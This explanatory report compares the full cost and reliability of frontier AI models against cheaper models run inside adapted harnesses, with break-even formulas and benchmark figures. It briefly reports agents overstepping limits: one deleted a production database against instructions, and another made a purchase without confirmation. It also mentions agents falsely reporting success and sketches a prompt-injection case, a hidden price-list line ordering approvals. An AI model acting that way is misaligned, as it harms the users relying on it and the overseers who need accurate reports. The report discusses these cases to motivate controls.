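# Replacing frontier AI models with cheaper models under stronger external controls

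## The choice between a stronger model and stronger controls

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions, such as looking up a record, sending a message or changing a database entry. An organisation that wants a dependable agent can pay for a frontier model, one of the most capable on sale, or it can run a cheaper model and spend part of the saving on software and people to control what the model does.

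In one task from *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model handles managers' requests for laptops and monitors. It must add up the prices, compare each department's total with its budget and emergency reserve, answer every manager, and strike items where a department is still over. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% in a plain setup. Gemma 4 26B, a small Google model, scored only 75.0% in the plain setup, but it reached 98.3%, at about 8% of Gemini's cost, when given a fixed plan, a shortened list of tools and a check that stops it from sending the same message twice. This task is somewhat favorable to the approach, since on three of the study's seven tasks the small model stayed more than 20 points behind even in a tailored setup.

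### Model and harness

The two models differ in their weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and stay fixed while it works. Customers pay to use a model by the token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long, and providers charge more for tokens the model writes than for tokens it reads. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* lists that frontier model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The August 2026 price list in Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives prices of $0.07 and $0.25 for gpt-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI has published. Both are less than a hundredth of the corresponding Claude Fable 5.2 prices.

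On its own, a model can only read and write text. To open a spreadsheet or send a message, it needs a harness, which is all the software around the model (some authors call it a "scaffold"). The harness sends the model the task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request such as "get the price of this monitor". The harness runs the request, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. This agent loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or reaches a limit.

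*What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) adds two conditions. The software must manage what enters the model's limited window of text, and it must include at least one control that works whether or not the model follows instructions. Usage is still unsettled. An engineer at Red Hat, the software company, uses the word "harness" only for the parts that make an agent more competent, and treats the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the agent can access, as a separate layer. A sandbox failure lets the agent do something it should never have been able to do, while a failure of guidance leads it to do a legitimate job badly.

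### Four controls and three failures

An external control is any part of the harness, or of the organisation that runs it, that prevents, catches or limits failures without changing the model's weights. There are four main kinds. Guidance gives the model instructions, ready-made plans and tools that fit the task. Checking sends each finished answer to a verifier, which may be a test, a program, another model or a person, to be accepted or rejected. Action limits restrict what the agent can do. One example is policy enforcement, in which code compares each proposed action with a set of rules and blocks whatever the rules do not allow. Escalation passes a case from the cheap model to a frontier model or a person.

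How much these help depends on what goes wrong. The budget agent may do the task badly, for example by forgetting the emergency reserve and rejecting a request it should have approved. It may also do damage that nobody asked for. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) notes that Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and that OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Or an outsider may manipulate the agent. A supplier could hide a line in a price list telling the agent to approve every order for that supplier's monitors. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions.

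One control rarely covers all of this. A verifier that checks only the finished answer comes too late to prevent damage along the way. *BizAgentBench* (Zhao, Tong and colleagues, 2026), a set of 50 tasks modelled on the workflows of a payments company, gives the example of an account that holds $60 and must never fall below $20. An agent breaks that rule by paying a $60 retainer, but refunds arrive later and the closing balance looks fine. Scored on outcomes alone, the small model Qwen3.8-27B reached its goal in 42.0% of runs. Counting rules broken along the way lowered the figure to 32.7%, so more than one in five of the apparent successes had broken a rule.

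Policy enforcement has roughly the opposite weakness. It would have stopped the $60 payment if someone had written the reserve rule into code. But it would still let the model turn down a manager's legitimate request, because refusing is a permitted action. Guidance can reduce both kinds of mistake, but it is only text, and the model reads it alongside any text an attacker has planted. In the Replit case, a written prohibition failed even without an attacker. Escalation depends on some sign of trouble, and there may be none. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *One Success Isn't Reliability* that many failed runs of business agents ended cleanly after valid changes to the records, with nothing in the reply or the tool calls to reveal the failure.

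### Measuring what gets through

A deployer with several controls in place needs to know the residual failure rate, which is the share of tasks that still end in an undetected failure after all controls have acted. The small model in the plain budget setup is wrong on 25% of tasks. If a verifier caught 80% of those wrong answers, the residual failure rate would be 5%, nearly twice the frontier model's 2.7% with no verifier. To match the frontier model, the verifier would have to catch about 89% of the wrong answers, and someone would still have to redo the ones it rejected.

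The failure rate must be lower when no person reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues note that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant under human review but an unacceptable autonomous system. The failure rate also does not reflect how severe the failures are. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% looks excellent on average, so Rabanser and colleagues exclude safety violations from their overall reliability score.

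An agent's average success rate per step can also be much higher than its success rate on whole tasks. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a five-step task with probability $0.95^5$, or about 77%. For nine steps, roughly the number of actions in the travel bookings that Li and colleagues tested, the probability is 63%. The formula is only a rough guide, since real steps are not independent. An agent may notice a slip and repair it, or build on an early mistake. Still, compounding errors are one reason engineers like to move steps from the model to ordinary code. If code handles two of the five steps without error, the probability of completing the task rises from 77% to 86%.

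The same agent can also succeed at a task today and fail at it tomorrow. Repeated success, written pass^k, is the probability that an agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, estimate it from *n* recorded attempts at each task, *c* of them successful, as

$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average over tasks of } \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

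The probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* attempts is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@k is never lower and is usually much higher. One agent in the study, which used GPT-5 to operate a desktop computer, succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of tasks and all ten times on about 36%.

Two agents can have the same 90% average success rate but fail in different ways. Suppose the first always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, while the second has a 10% chance of failing any task on each attempt. If each agent attempts every task ten times, the first will succeed all ten times on 90% of the tasks, and the second on about 35%. The first agent's deployer can find the tasks it fails and send them elsewhere, but the second agent's failures are random, so its deployer must check everything.

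Cheap models seem to lean towards erratic failure. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.50% and succeeded in all 20 attempts on 47.53% of tasks. Qwen3.8-27B was not far behind on average, at 51.70%, but succeeded in all 20 attempts on only 10.93% of tasks. It succeeded at least once on 89.35%, so there were nearly four tasks in five that it could do, but not dependably.

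In apparent contrast, Rabanser and colleagues report that smaller models in their tests were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Part of the disagreement may come from how they define consistency. Their score for a task is $(2p-1)^2$, where *p* is the success rate on that task, so a task the agent always fails gets the maximum score. This is a sensible measure of predictability, but a high score is a poor reason to choose a small model because the model may be failing consistently.

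A better average also doesn't guarantee better repeated success. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing work, GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 0.40 and GLM-5.2 averaged 0.29, but their scores for repeated success over eight attempts were 0.07 and 0.16. A buyer who chose by average would have picked the less dependable model. All these pass^k figures are forecasts only if the attempts are independent and the setup stays fixed, as *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking agents, makes explicit. A provider breaks the second condition when it updates its model.

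### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In the spring of 2026, several technology executives treated heavy use of AI, known as "tokenmaxxing", as a mark of a good employee. Nvidia's chief executive said something was wrong if a $500,000 engineer was not using $250,000 in tokens. By July this enthusiasm had faded. O'Brien (2026), in *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*, reported for the Associated Press that companies saw their costs rise without a similar rise in productivity. Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, told him that her clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. She gave the example of a firm with 20,000 developers spending $200 per developer per month, or $4 million a month that no manager had planned for. She said many users ran a top model even to write emails. Companies began to look for software that sends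 easy queries to cheaper models, and some turned to cheaper suppliers.

Some of the people in O'Brien's report have something to sell. One works for a company that supplies open models, and Microsoft's chief executive voiced his doubts while promoting Microsoft's own approach. A month earlier, Huang, Brookhart and Patel (2026) had talked to more than 50 business customers for *TokenBudgeting*. They thought the reported retreat was overstated and came from poor incentives at a few firms such as Meta and Uber. But they too found that token budgets had become the norm. A team with a fixed budget has to decide which tasks to run on a frontier model, because each one leaves less money for the others.

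### Two opposed intuitions

Many engineers treat safety and reliability as properties of the whole system. Rabanser and colleagues draw on aviation and nuclear engineering, which require a system to behave consistently, limit the damage when it fails and degrade predictably under stress. Macedo applies this view to agents that report a success that never happened. He considers asking the model not to do this the weakest control, and says the robust remedy is code that checks the agent's claim against the actual records. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) goes further, claiming that the harness, "not the model", determines what an agent can perceive and how it acts. That seems too strong, since the model still chooses among the actions the harness makes available.

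There is evidence for the milder version. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, so a stronger model is less of a shortcut than its price suggests. And Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues raised GPT-5's repeated success over three attempts from 0.454 to 0.576 merely by rewriting the task instructions to make the success criteria explicit. (They took those criteria from the scoring code, which a real deployer would not have. Somebody in the organisation would need to know them and write them down.)

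The opposing intuition is that controls cannot supply judgement a model lacks. A rule has to exist before the case it governs, and code can enforce the right rule only once someone has picked it. In Zhao and colleagues' test, the model has to pick it from documents that include outdated and conflicting guidance, as a real company's do. An expired insurance policy, for example, may still cover an incident from before it expired. Controls also add little when a model is very weak. Qwen3.5-9B did not achieve all of a task's goals in any of its 150 runs, so even a perfect verifier would have had nothing to accept. Yang and colleagues succeeded with the budget agent but still conclude that harnesses "cannot fully replace missing core model capabilities". Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for ambitious technical work where judgement and accuracy matter most. The company has a commercial interest in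 that advice, although on the same page it recommends another of its models for most everyday work.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether a task presents the same difficulties each time. Equipment requests raise much the same questions in much the same order, so a person or another AI system can work out the answers once and build them into the harness. A dispute over which of two contradictory notices governs a payment may never recur in the same form, but a frontier model may not resolve it correctly either. On Zhao and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 succeeded within the rules in 64.0% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 61.3%, and GPT-6 Sol completed only 40.0% of the tasks in all three attempts. An organisation that used either model for this kind of work would still need controls.

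The two options are also connected. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), developers now train frontier models with particular harnesses in the loop, and harnesses tend to become simpler as models take over what the extra code used to do. Testing a cheap model in a harness built for a frontier model therefore measures the mismatch between model and harness as well as the difference in ability. Gemma's 75.0% in the plain setup partly reflects that setup.

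## Comparing the full cost of the two systems

A price list gives the cost of a million tokens. It leaves out how many tokens a task takes, what the controls cost to run, and what the organisation loses when a wrong answer gets through. With those included, the average cost of a task is

$$\text{cost per task} = M + C + R + uL + \frac{F}{N}$$

Here *M* is the cost of model use, *C* the running cost of the controls and *R* the cost of human review. The residual failure rate is *u*, and *L* is the average loss from one undetected failure. *F* is the fixed cost of setting the system up and maintaining it, and *N* is the number of tasks it handles before someone replaces it. A frontier model also needs a harness and usually some review, so a fair comparison requires applying the full formula to both systems.

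### Estimating each term

Model use is the easiest cost to measure, because providers report the tokens in every call, but an average over successful runs alone will understate it. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) found that the median failed run of a coding agent read about twice as many tokens as the median successful one. A failing agent tends to keep trying, and the provider bills for those attempts too.

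Ignoring caching has the opposite effect. The agent loop resends earlier text at every step, and providers charge much less for text they have just processed. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, a fortieth of its price for new tokens. When Alier Forment and colleagues took 90% off the price of cached text, their cost estimate for GLM-5.2 fell from about 12 cents per task to about 2.

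An organisation that runs an open model on its own or rented hardware pays by the hour, whether or not there is work to do. In *Does your harness matter more than your model?*, a test by the Belgian research institute imec, one Nvidia chip rented at $4.54 an hour ran Qwen3.8-27B through as many as 31 coding tasks an hour, or about 15 cents a task. If a company kept the same chip on all day for 50 tasks, each would cost about $2.18.

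The running cost of controls covers verifiers, extra model calls and the machines that host a sandbox. This cost is hard to separate from the cost of model use because controls also change how much the model reads and writes. When Yang and colleagues adapted their harness to Gemma 4 26B, the cost of a budget request fell from $0.039 to $0.017, probably in part because the check for repeated messages stopped the model from repeating itself. On website administration, the adapted harness raised the cost from $0.071 to $0.165. The safest approach is to measure control and model costs together on the finished system.

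The average cost of review per task is the cost of the reviewer's time multiplied by the share of tasks reviewed, and it can easily exceed all the costs above. Two minutes of work at $30 an hour costs $1, which is more than the $0.894 that Gemini 3.1 Pro cost for an entire attendance audit in Yang and colleagues' study. If the cheaper system needs a person to look at every audit and the frontier system does not, the cheaper system no longer saves money.

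To estimate the residual failure rate, someone has to take a sample of answers that passed all the controls and compare them with correct answers worked out independently. The loss per failure is harder to estimate, but records of what past human mistakes led to, such as refunds, hours of rework, penalties and lost customers, are a reasonable start. If failures differ a lot in severity, the deployer should estimate a rate and a loss for each kind, multiply the two, and add up the results.

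### The break-even loss

Often nobody can put a convincing number on *L*. It may still be possible to say whether it is above or below a threshold. Let *K* stand for all the costs per task except losses, so that $K = M + C + R + F/N$. The two systems cost the same when

$$K_{\text{frontier}} + u_{\text{frontier}}L = K_{\text{cheap}} + u_{\text{cheap}}L$$

and solving for *L* gives the break-even loss:

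$$L^* = \frac{K_{\text{frontier}} - K_{\text{cheap}}}{u_{\text{cheap}} - u_{\text{frontier}}}$$

The numerator is the saving per task, and the denominator is the number of extra undetected failures per task. If an undetected failure costs more than $L^*$ on average, the frontier model is the cheaper choice.

Yang and colleagues' figures for website administration show how this works. Gemini cost $2.011 per task and succeeded on 76.7% of tasks. Gemma in its adapted harness cost $0.165 and succeeded on 45.6%. Gemma therefore saves $1.846 per task and fails on 31.1 more tasks in every hundred, and $1.846 / 0.311 is about $5.94. A mistake that takes someone on $30 an hour twelve minutes to find and fix costs $6, so Gemini would be the better buy for most shops, even at twelve times the price. (The researchers kept only website tasks that a frontier model could solve, which tilts this comparison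 towards Gemini.)

The same calculation for all seven of the study's tasks gives very different thresholds:

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemma 4 26B, adapted harness | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code refactoring | $1.116, 86.1% | $0.147, 65.0% | $4.59 |
| Website administration | $2.011, 76.7% | $0.165, 45.6% | $5.94 |
| Stock alerts | $5.785, 86.7% | $0.089, 58.9% | $20.49 |
| Attendance auditing | $0.894, 96.5% | $0.027, 95.7% | $108 |
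| Budget approval | $0.219, 97.3% | $0.017, 98.3% | none |
| Anomaly detection | $1.450, 98.9% | $0.033, 99.4% | none |
| Writing browser tests | $0.667, 85.7% | $0.021, 98.1% | none |

In the last three rows, Gemma was cheaper than Gemini and at least as accurate, so Gemini would not be worth its higher cost, however large the loss from an error. The stock-alert row shows why it helps to try more than one small model. Qwen3-Coder 30B, also in an adapted harness, got 96.7% of those tasks right at $0.061 per task, which makes the $20.49 threshold for Gemma irrelevant.

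The $108 break-even loss for attendance auditing depends on a gap between Gemma's and Gemini's failure rates that is too small to trust. With 60 test tasks run three times each, the gap of 0.8 percentage points amounts to one or two runs. Another round of testing could easily have put Gemma ahead, leaving no break-even loss, or three points behind, lowering it to $29. A more useful figure is about $17, the break-even loss if Gemma's true failure rate were five points higher than Gemini's, which is about the most these data leave plausible. That would probably cover correcting the next month's pay after a wrong audit, but not a dispute with an employee.

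All of these thresholds treat every failure as undetected, but real systems should be able to catch some. Suppose the same check catches 80% of the wrong answers from either model on website administration. Gemma's extra undetected failures fall from 31.1 to 6.2 per hundred tasks, and if rejected answers cost nothing to handle, the break-even loss rises to about $30. However, the check rejects about 25 more answers per hundred tasks from Gemma than from the other model. If each rejected answer costs $5 to handle, the extra rejections use up $1.24 of the $1.85 per-task saving and reduce the break-even loss to about $10. At $7.42 each, they use up the whole saving.

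Both models need to get the check, because comparing a carefully controlled cheap model with an uncontrolled frontier model mostly measures the effect of the controls. If only Gemma's answers were checked, Gemma would leave undetected failures on 10.9% of tasks and Gemini on 23.3%, so the cheaper system would look safer. With the same check, Gemini would leave undetected failures on only 4.7%.

### Cost per successful result

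A simpler measure divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines this for a model *m* and a problem *p* as

$$\text{cost-of-pass} = \frac{C_m(p)}{R_m(p)}$$

where $C_m(p)$ is the expected cost of one attempt and $R_m(p)$ is the probability that it gives a correct answer. If attempts are independent, the model needs $1/R_m(p)$ of them on average to get its first correct answer, so the ratio is the expected spending per correct answer. For website administration it comes to about $2.62 for Gemini and $0.36 for Gemma. By this measure Gemma is seven times cheaper, at a job it gets wrong more than half the time.

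That would be the right conclusion if somebody could recognise a correct answer for free and throw the wrong ones away. Writing code that has to pass a thorough set of tests comes fairly close. On a live shop, a wrong attempt may already have changed a price or cancelled an order. Gemma makes about 1.19 wrong attempts for each correct one, and Gemini about 0.30. If every wrong attempt does damage worth *L*, the cost per correct answer becomes

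$$\frac{C + (1-R)L}{R}$$

and the two models break even at a loss of only $2.54. This is less than half the $5.94 above, because here the agent keeps trying until it succeeds, and every retry is another chance to do harm.

The independence assumption also favors weak models. If Gemma always solves some website tasks and never solves the others, retries don't help. *Cost-of-Pass* handles this correctly for a single problem, where a success probability of zero makes the cost infinite. But dividing an average cost by an average success rate, as in the figures of $2.62 and $0.36, hides the tasks that the model can never solve.

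### How the harness drives token use

The same model can cost very different amounts in different harnesses, even when none of them adds checks. Alier Forment and colleagues tested seven agent harnesses and five models on one job, though not in every combination. The agent had to find an issue in an online code repository, create a branch, apply a supplied change, save it, open a request to merge it, and report how many files were in a folder. The researchers then inspected the repository to see what the agent had done.

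The median successful run read 14,660 tokens in pi, the leanest harness, and 288,808 in qwen-code, the heaviest, or about twenty times as many. The amount of text the models wrote varied by a factor of only 1.7, so nearly all the difference came from what the harness sent to the model. Claude Code, for example, included descriptions of 27 built-in tools with each request, and an agent's first request contained about 22,000 tokens before any mention of the task. The loop repeats all this at every step, so a harness that needs more steps sends its overhead more often.

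The spread was widest for the smallest model, Qwen3.6-27B. It finished the job with 17,416 tokens in a minimal harness called Tau. It also finished in OpenAI's Codex with an attached server that offered 44 more tools, but that took 108 tool calls and 2,418,828 tokens, 139 times as many as in Tau. A buyer who tested only the second setup might have concluded that the model was too expensive to use.

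These extremes come from single runs of one short job. When the researchers repeated identical setups, the results typically varied by a factor of 1.5, and once by more than 5, so differences of less than about twofold mean little. Their main comparison also priced cached text at the full rate. In runs without the extra server, providers or local machines had cached between 77% and 98% of the text, so the gap in an actual bill would often be narrower than the gap in tokens.

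imec found much smaller differences. It ran three of the same harnesses, Claude Code, Codex and Pi, on 64 coding tasks with two open models. Success rates ranged only from 44% to 52%. With Qwen3.8-27B, the hardware cost of the whole set stayed between about $9 and $10.26. With GLM-5.3-Flash it was $22.80 under Codex and about $45 under the other two. imec describes this as a rise from $0.35 to $0.70 per resolved task, but those figures divide the bill by all 64 tasks. Counting only the tasks that the agents solved, the cost was about $0.69 under Codex and $1.41 under Claude Code.

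Pi was the cheapest harness in the seven-way comparison but had no cost advantage in imec's test, probably because the tasks were much longer. Pi used about 5.4 million input tokens per task in imec's test, compared with fewer than 15,000 in the repository job. In a long coding session, most of the text is files and test results, which any harness has to send, so a few thousand tokens of tool descriptions hardly matter. A lean harness should therefore save the most on short, frequent jobs, which are also the jobs where a cheap model is most likely to be good enough.

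Averages from clean runs can also leave out the most expensive runs. One or two of imec's agents running under Pi repeatedly got stuck and produced gibberish until a four-hour limit stopped them. imec excluded those runs from its Pi figures. Four hours on the single-chip setup cost about $18, nearly twice the normal bill for all 64 tasks. A limit on time or steps caps this expense and is one of the cheapest controls available.

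### What capability cost in late 2026

An organisation can use public measurements to shortlist models before testing them on its own tasks. The Intelligence Index on Artificial Analysis' *Meta* page combines nine tests that cover office work, coding, science and factual knowledge, and the firm also records each model's cost per index task. Many models have an effort setting, which controls how much reasoning text they generate before answering, so one model can have several combinations of score and cost. The table combines figures for Meta's models with those on Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic* page.

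| Model and effort setting | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 65 | $26.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | 62 | $9.08 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, low | 54 | $3.10 |
| Muse Wonder, maximum | 44 | $6.95 |
| Muse Ember, maximum | 36 | $0.14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, maximum | 36 | $0.41 |

Near the top of its range, raising Claude Fable 5.2's score from 62 to 65 nearly triples its cost. At low effort, the same model outscores Muse Wonder by ten points at less than half the cost. A deployer who has ruled out a frontier model because of its cost at maximum effort should therefore check the cost at low effort before building an alternative.

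List prices are a poor guide to the difference in cost per task between Claude Fable 5.2 and Muse Ember. Claude Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token, but per task it costs about 190 times as much at maximum effort and 22 times as much at low effort.

An index score cannot go into the break-even formula because it is not a success rate. Even as a ranking, it can mislead for a particular kind of work. Muse Ember is eight points behind Muse Wonder overall, but according to Artificial Analysis' *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* (2026), both score about 68% on a test of automating workflows in business software. For that work, paying fifty times as much for Muse Wonder would apparently bring no improvement. The index is still useful for choosing candidates, since Yang and colleagues found that small models with higher benchmark scores also did better after harness adaptation.

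### Falling prices

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that the price per token at an equivalent level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, though at different speeds for different tasks. A tenfold fall over that period means the price halved about every seven months. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds slower declines, with prices halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Much of the difference may arise because Du tracks market tiers, whose models improve over time, while Epoch AI holds performance constant.

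Individual launches can lower costs far more abruptly. Muse Spark 1.3, which Artificial Analysis (2026) covered on 2 September, scores 37 on the current index at $2.39 per task. Less than ten weeks later, in early November, Muse Ember scored 36 at $0.14, a seventeenth of the cost. Its successor scored 41 at $0.08 four weeks after that (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember 1.1 scores 41 on the Intelligence Index*, 2026). These figures come from one company's product line during a price war, so extrapolating from them would be rash. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, describes the price pressure in September, when OpenAI halved costs for its top business customers on two new models and xAI lost much of its price advantage to new releases within 24 hours. She also notes the strain on margins, and prices that suppliers set to win customers may not last.

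The best available model does not necessarily get cheaper to use. Claude Fable 5.1 kept the input and output prices of Claude Fable 5, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it cost 20% more per task at maximum effort because it produced about 1.7 times as much output. The increase would have been much larger without a large cut in the price of cached text. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts that newly solvable tasks can be expensive at first but questions whether they stay expensive, since the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. That fall benefits deployers whose tasks stay the same, but may not benefit those who always buy the newest model at its highest setting.

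### Fixed costs and the life of a harness

A fixed cost matters less when it is spread over more tasks. Yang and colleagues budgeted $20 for each automated search for a better harness, and they calculate that the savings cover this after 13 tasks on average. However, they ran three searches for each combination of task and model and kept the best result, so repeating their method would cost closer to $60. The break-even point also varies widely. Qwen3-Coder saves $5.72 per stock-alert task and would recover $60 after 11 tasks, while Gemma saves only 20 cents per budget request and would need about 300 requests.

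These are still small numbers, but they leave out the people. The search needs test tasks with known right answers, and someone has to write them. Someone also has to connect the agent to the company's records and keep an eye on it. If this takes an engineer two weeks, at an assumed cost of $10,000, the attendance agent has to complete about 11,500 audits before it breaks even, and the budget agent about 50,000 requests. Any extra undetected failures push the date back further. In general the number of tasks needed is

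$$N^* = \frac{F}{\text{saving per task} - \text{extra undetected failures per task} \times L}$$

where *F* is now the extra fixed cost of the cheap system, and the saving leaves fixed costs out.

Falling prices make this worse, because the saving shrinks while the harness is in use. The attendance agent saves $0.867 per audit only as long as the alternative costs $0.894. Once some new model can do audits equally well in a plain setup for 10 cents, the adapted harness saves at most 10 cents. Suppose the saving starts at *s* per task, the volume is *v* tasks a year, and the saving halves every *h* years. Then everything the harness will ever save adds up to

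$$\int_0^\infty s\,v\,2^{-t/h}\,dt = \frac{s\,v\,h}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,s\,v\,h$$

If the fixed cost is higher than that, the harness never pays for itself, however long it stays in service.

At 10,000 attendance audits a year and constant prices, the agent saves $8,670 a year and recovers the $10,000 spent on the engineer in about 14 months. If the annual saving halves every 1.10 years, as Du's rate for economy models would suggest, payback takes just over two years. If it halves every seven months, in line with the Epoch AI figures, the total saving never exceeds about $7,300, and the project loses money even though the agent works as intended.

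Upkeep also shortens the useful life of a harness. Moving to a newer cheap model maintains the saving, but Yang and colleagues found that adaptations for one small model did not transfer cleanly to another, and they conclude that the search for adaptations has to start again with each new model. Replacing a model can also cause problems even when the new one scores better. Muse Ember 1.1 answers more factual questions correctly than Muse Ember, but it also attempts more of them, and its hallucination rate is 24.2%, up from 17.4%. A harness that relied on the old model to decline when unsure would let more wrong answers through after the upgrade.

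Part of the investment keeps its value when the model changes. Test tasks with known answers remain useful for every later model, and once they exist, another round of searching costs $60, which the attendance agent's savings would cover in about 70 audits. Limits on what an agent may do are useful with any model. The part that loses its value is mostly code that compensates for one model's weaknesses, so it makes sense to spend little on it. Where that code would be expensive, a company can also wait. Six months of audits on Gemini instead of Gemma would cost the company in this example about $4,300 in lost savings, less than half the price of the engineer.

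## Adapting the harness to the cheap model's failures

A harness built for a frontier model describes the task in a few sentences, offers every available tool and leaves the planning to the model. A cheap model often fails in that setup for reasons that have little to do with the hard part of the task. It may pick the wrong tool out of forty, or fail to apply a limit it was given twenty steps earlier. Yang and colleagues describe a method for having the harness handle such recurring difficulties instead of the model.

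### Finding the failure and choosing a repair

The developer starts with a set of cases with known answers, runs the cheap model on some of them, and keeps the full record of each failed run to find the step that went wrong. An agent that approved a request it should have refused may have called the wrong tool, broken a rule it had read, assumed something false about the company, lost track of the budget, or started with a plan that could not work. Yang and colleagues classify failures by which of the model's abilities failed, and match each class to changes in the context (what the model reads), the tools (what it can do) or the control loop (the code that runs the model).

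| What failed | Typical signs | Changes that can help |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Wrong tool, malformed call | Hide tools the task does not need; combine a common sequence of calls into one tool; add examples to tool descriptions |
| Instruction following | Broken rule, wrong output format | Repeat the key rules; build a rule into a tool; run a check before or after a tool call |
| Knowledge | False assumptions about the company or its data | Write the missing facts into the instructions or into a tool |
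| Long context | Forgotten instructions, repeated failed actions | Shorten or remove old results; make tool output compact; hand part of the job to a second agent |
| Planning | Early stopping, steps that lead nowhere | Supply a step-by-step plan; move several steps into one tool |

One failure can have several causes, and fixes have side effects. Extra instructions supply a missing fact but give the model more text to keep track of, and each new tool gives it another option to choose from.

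Some repairs are purely mechanical. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested a harness that shortens older tool results as the context window fills up and intervenes when the agent repeats itself or stalls. On 169 coding tasks with a small window of 20,480 tokens, the same model produced 72 complete solutions with this harness, up from 43.

The developer then has to test the change on cases that played no part in designing it, and count what it broke as well as what it fixed. If an agent succeeds on a share *p* of tasks, and a change rescues a share *r* of the failures but spoils a share *b* of the successes, the net gain is

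$$(1-p)\,r - p\,b$$

Suppose a change to the harness fixes 20% of the tasks an agent fails and breaks 5% of those it passes. An agent with a 30% success rate gains 12.5 percentage points, while one with a 90% success rate loses 2.5. *TransHarness* (2026) uses this reasoning to explain why strong agents are harder to improve. By the same reasoning, a repair that helped a cheap model early on may hurt it once other repairs have raised its success rate.

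Small tests of a harness change can easily mislead. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three popular coding harnesses, then reran them with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness. Liu and Han calculate that a test with 45 tasks detects a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time. A team with 40 test cases should therefore rerun the old harness alongside the new one before trusting an eight-point gain. As another safeguard, the AI agent that edits the harness in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026) must predict which tasks each edit will improve or worsen, and the next round of runs tests those predictions.

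### How the budget agent improved

In the budget-approval task, Gemma 4 26B's plain harness had a short prompt and a broad set of tools for the company's systems. Gemma had to work out the procedure itself.

Yang and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro, the frontier model that served as the benchmark, to repair this. In each round, a program picked one of the harnesses tried so far and ran Gemma in it on a batch of training cases. Gemini read the records of those runs, the harness code and notes on earlier attempts, and then edited the code. If the edited harness did better on the same batch, the program ran it on a separate validation set and kept it if it improved on earlier candidates.

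After 23 rounds, the harness differed in three main ways. The prompt set out a fixed sequence of steps, the list of tools was shorter, and a hook (code that runs whenever the model tries to use a certain tool) compared each outgoing message with those already sent to that manager. If the text was identical, the hook blocked the message and prompted Gemma to go on to the next step or finish. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, and the average time per case fell from 77 seconds to 33. The study gives only the combined effect of the three changes, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the hook.

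Using a cheaper Gemini model to edit the harness allowed more rounds of search for the same money, but its diagnoses and the final harnesses were worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with the raw records of failed runs than with tidied summaries, which sometimes left out the detail that explained the failure. Several independent searches also worked better than one long one. It therefore makes sense to pay for a frontier model while designing the harness and run the cheap model afterwards.

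### Seven tasks and three small models

Yang and colleagues repeated this search for seven business tasks and three small models. Each task had 50 or 100 cases. They used a fifth of the cases for the search, another fifth to choose between candidates, and the rest for the final test, which each system ran three times.

| Model | Average in plain harness | Average in adapted harness | Cost per case, adapted |
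|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 31.4% | 80.2% | $0.071 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 26.9% | 74.8% | $0.064 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 9.5% | 25.0% | $0.099 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.7% | not tested | $1.735 (plain) |

Adaptation significantly improved results in 16 of the 21 combinations of task and model, and by the researchers' count it closed the gap to Gemini in seven. The small model scored higher than Gemini in only five combinations, so the seven presumably include two in which it scored slightly lower. Gemma's average is 89% of Gemini's at 4% of the cost.

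The largest improvement was on a task that involves finding anomalies in sensor data, where Gemma went from 5.0% to 99.4%. Its adapted harness had a new database tool that kept large query results out of the conversation. It also had seven tools instead of more than 40, and included the company's naming conventions for tables. None of these changes does the analysis, which suggests that Gemma could already analyse the data but could not access it. Most repairs were similarly simple. Of the optimised harnesses, 86% added context, 43% created tools and 29% filtered or reorganised the existing ones. None succeeded by delegating work to additional agents, perhaps because small models are poor at managing them.

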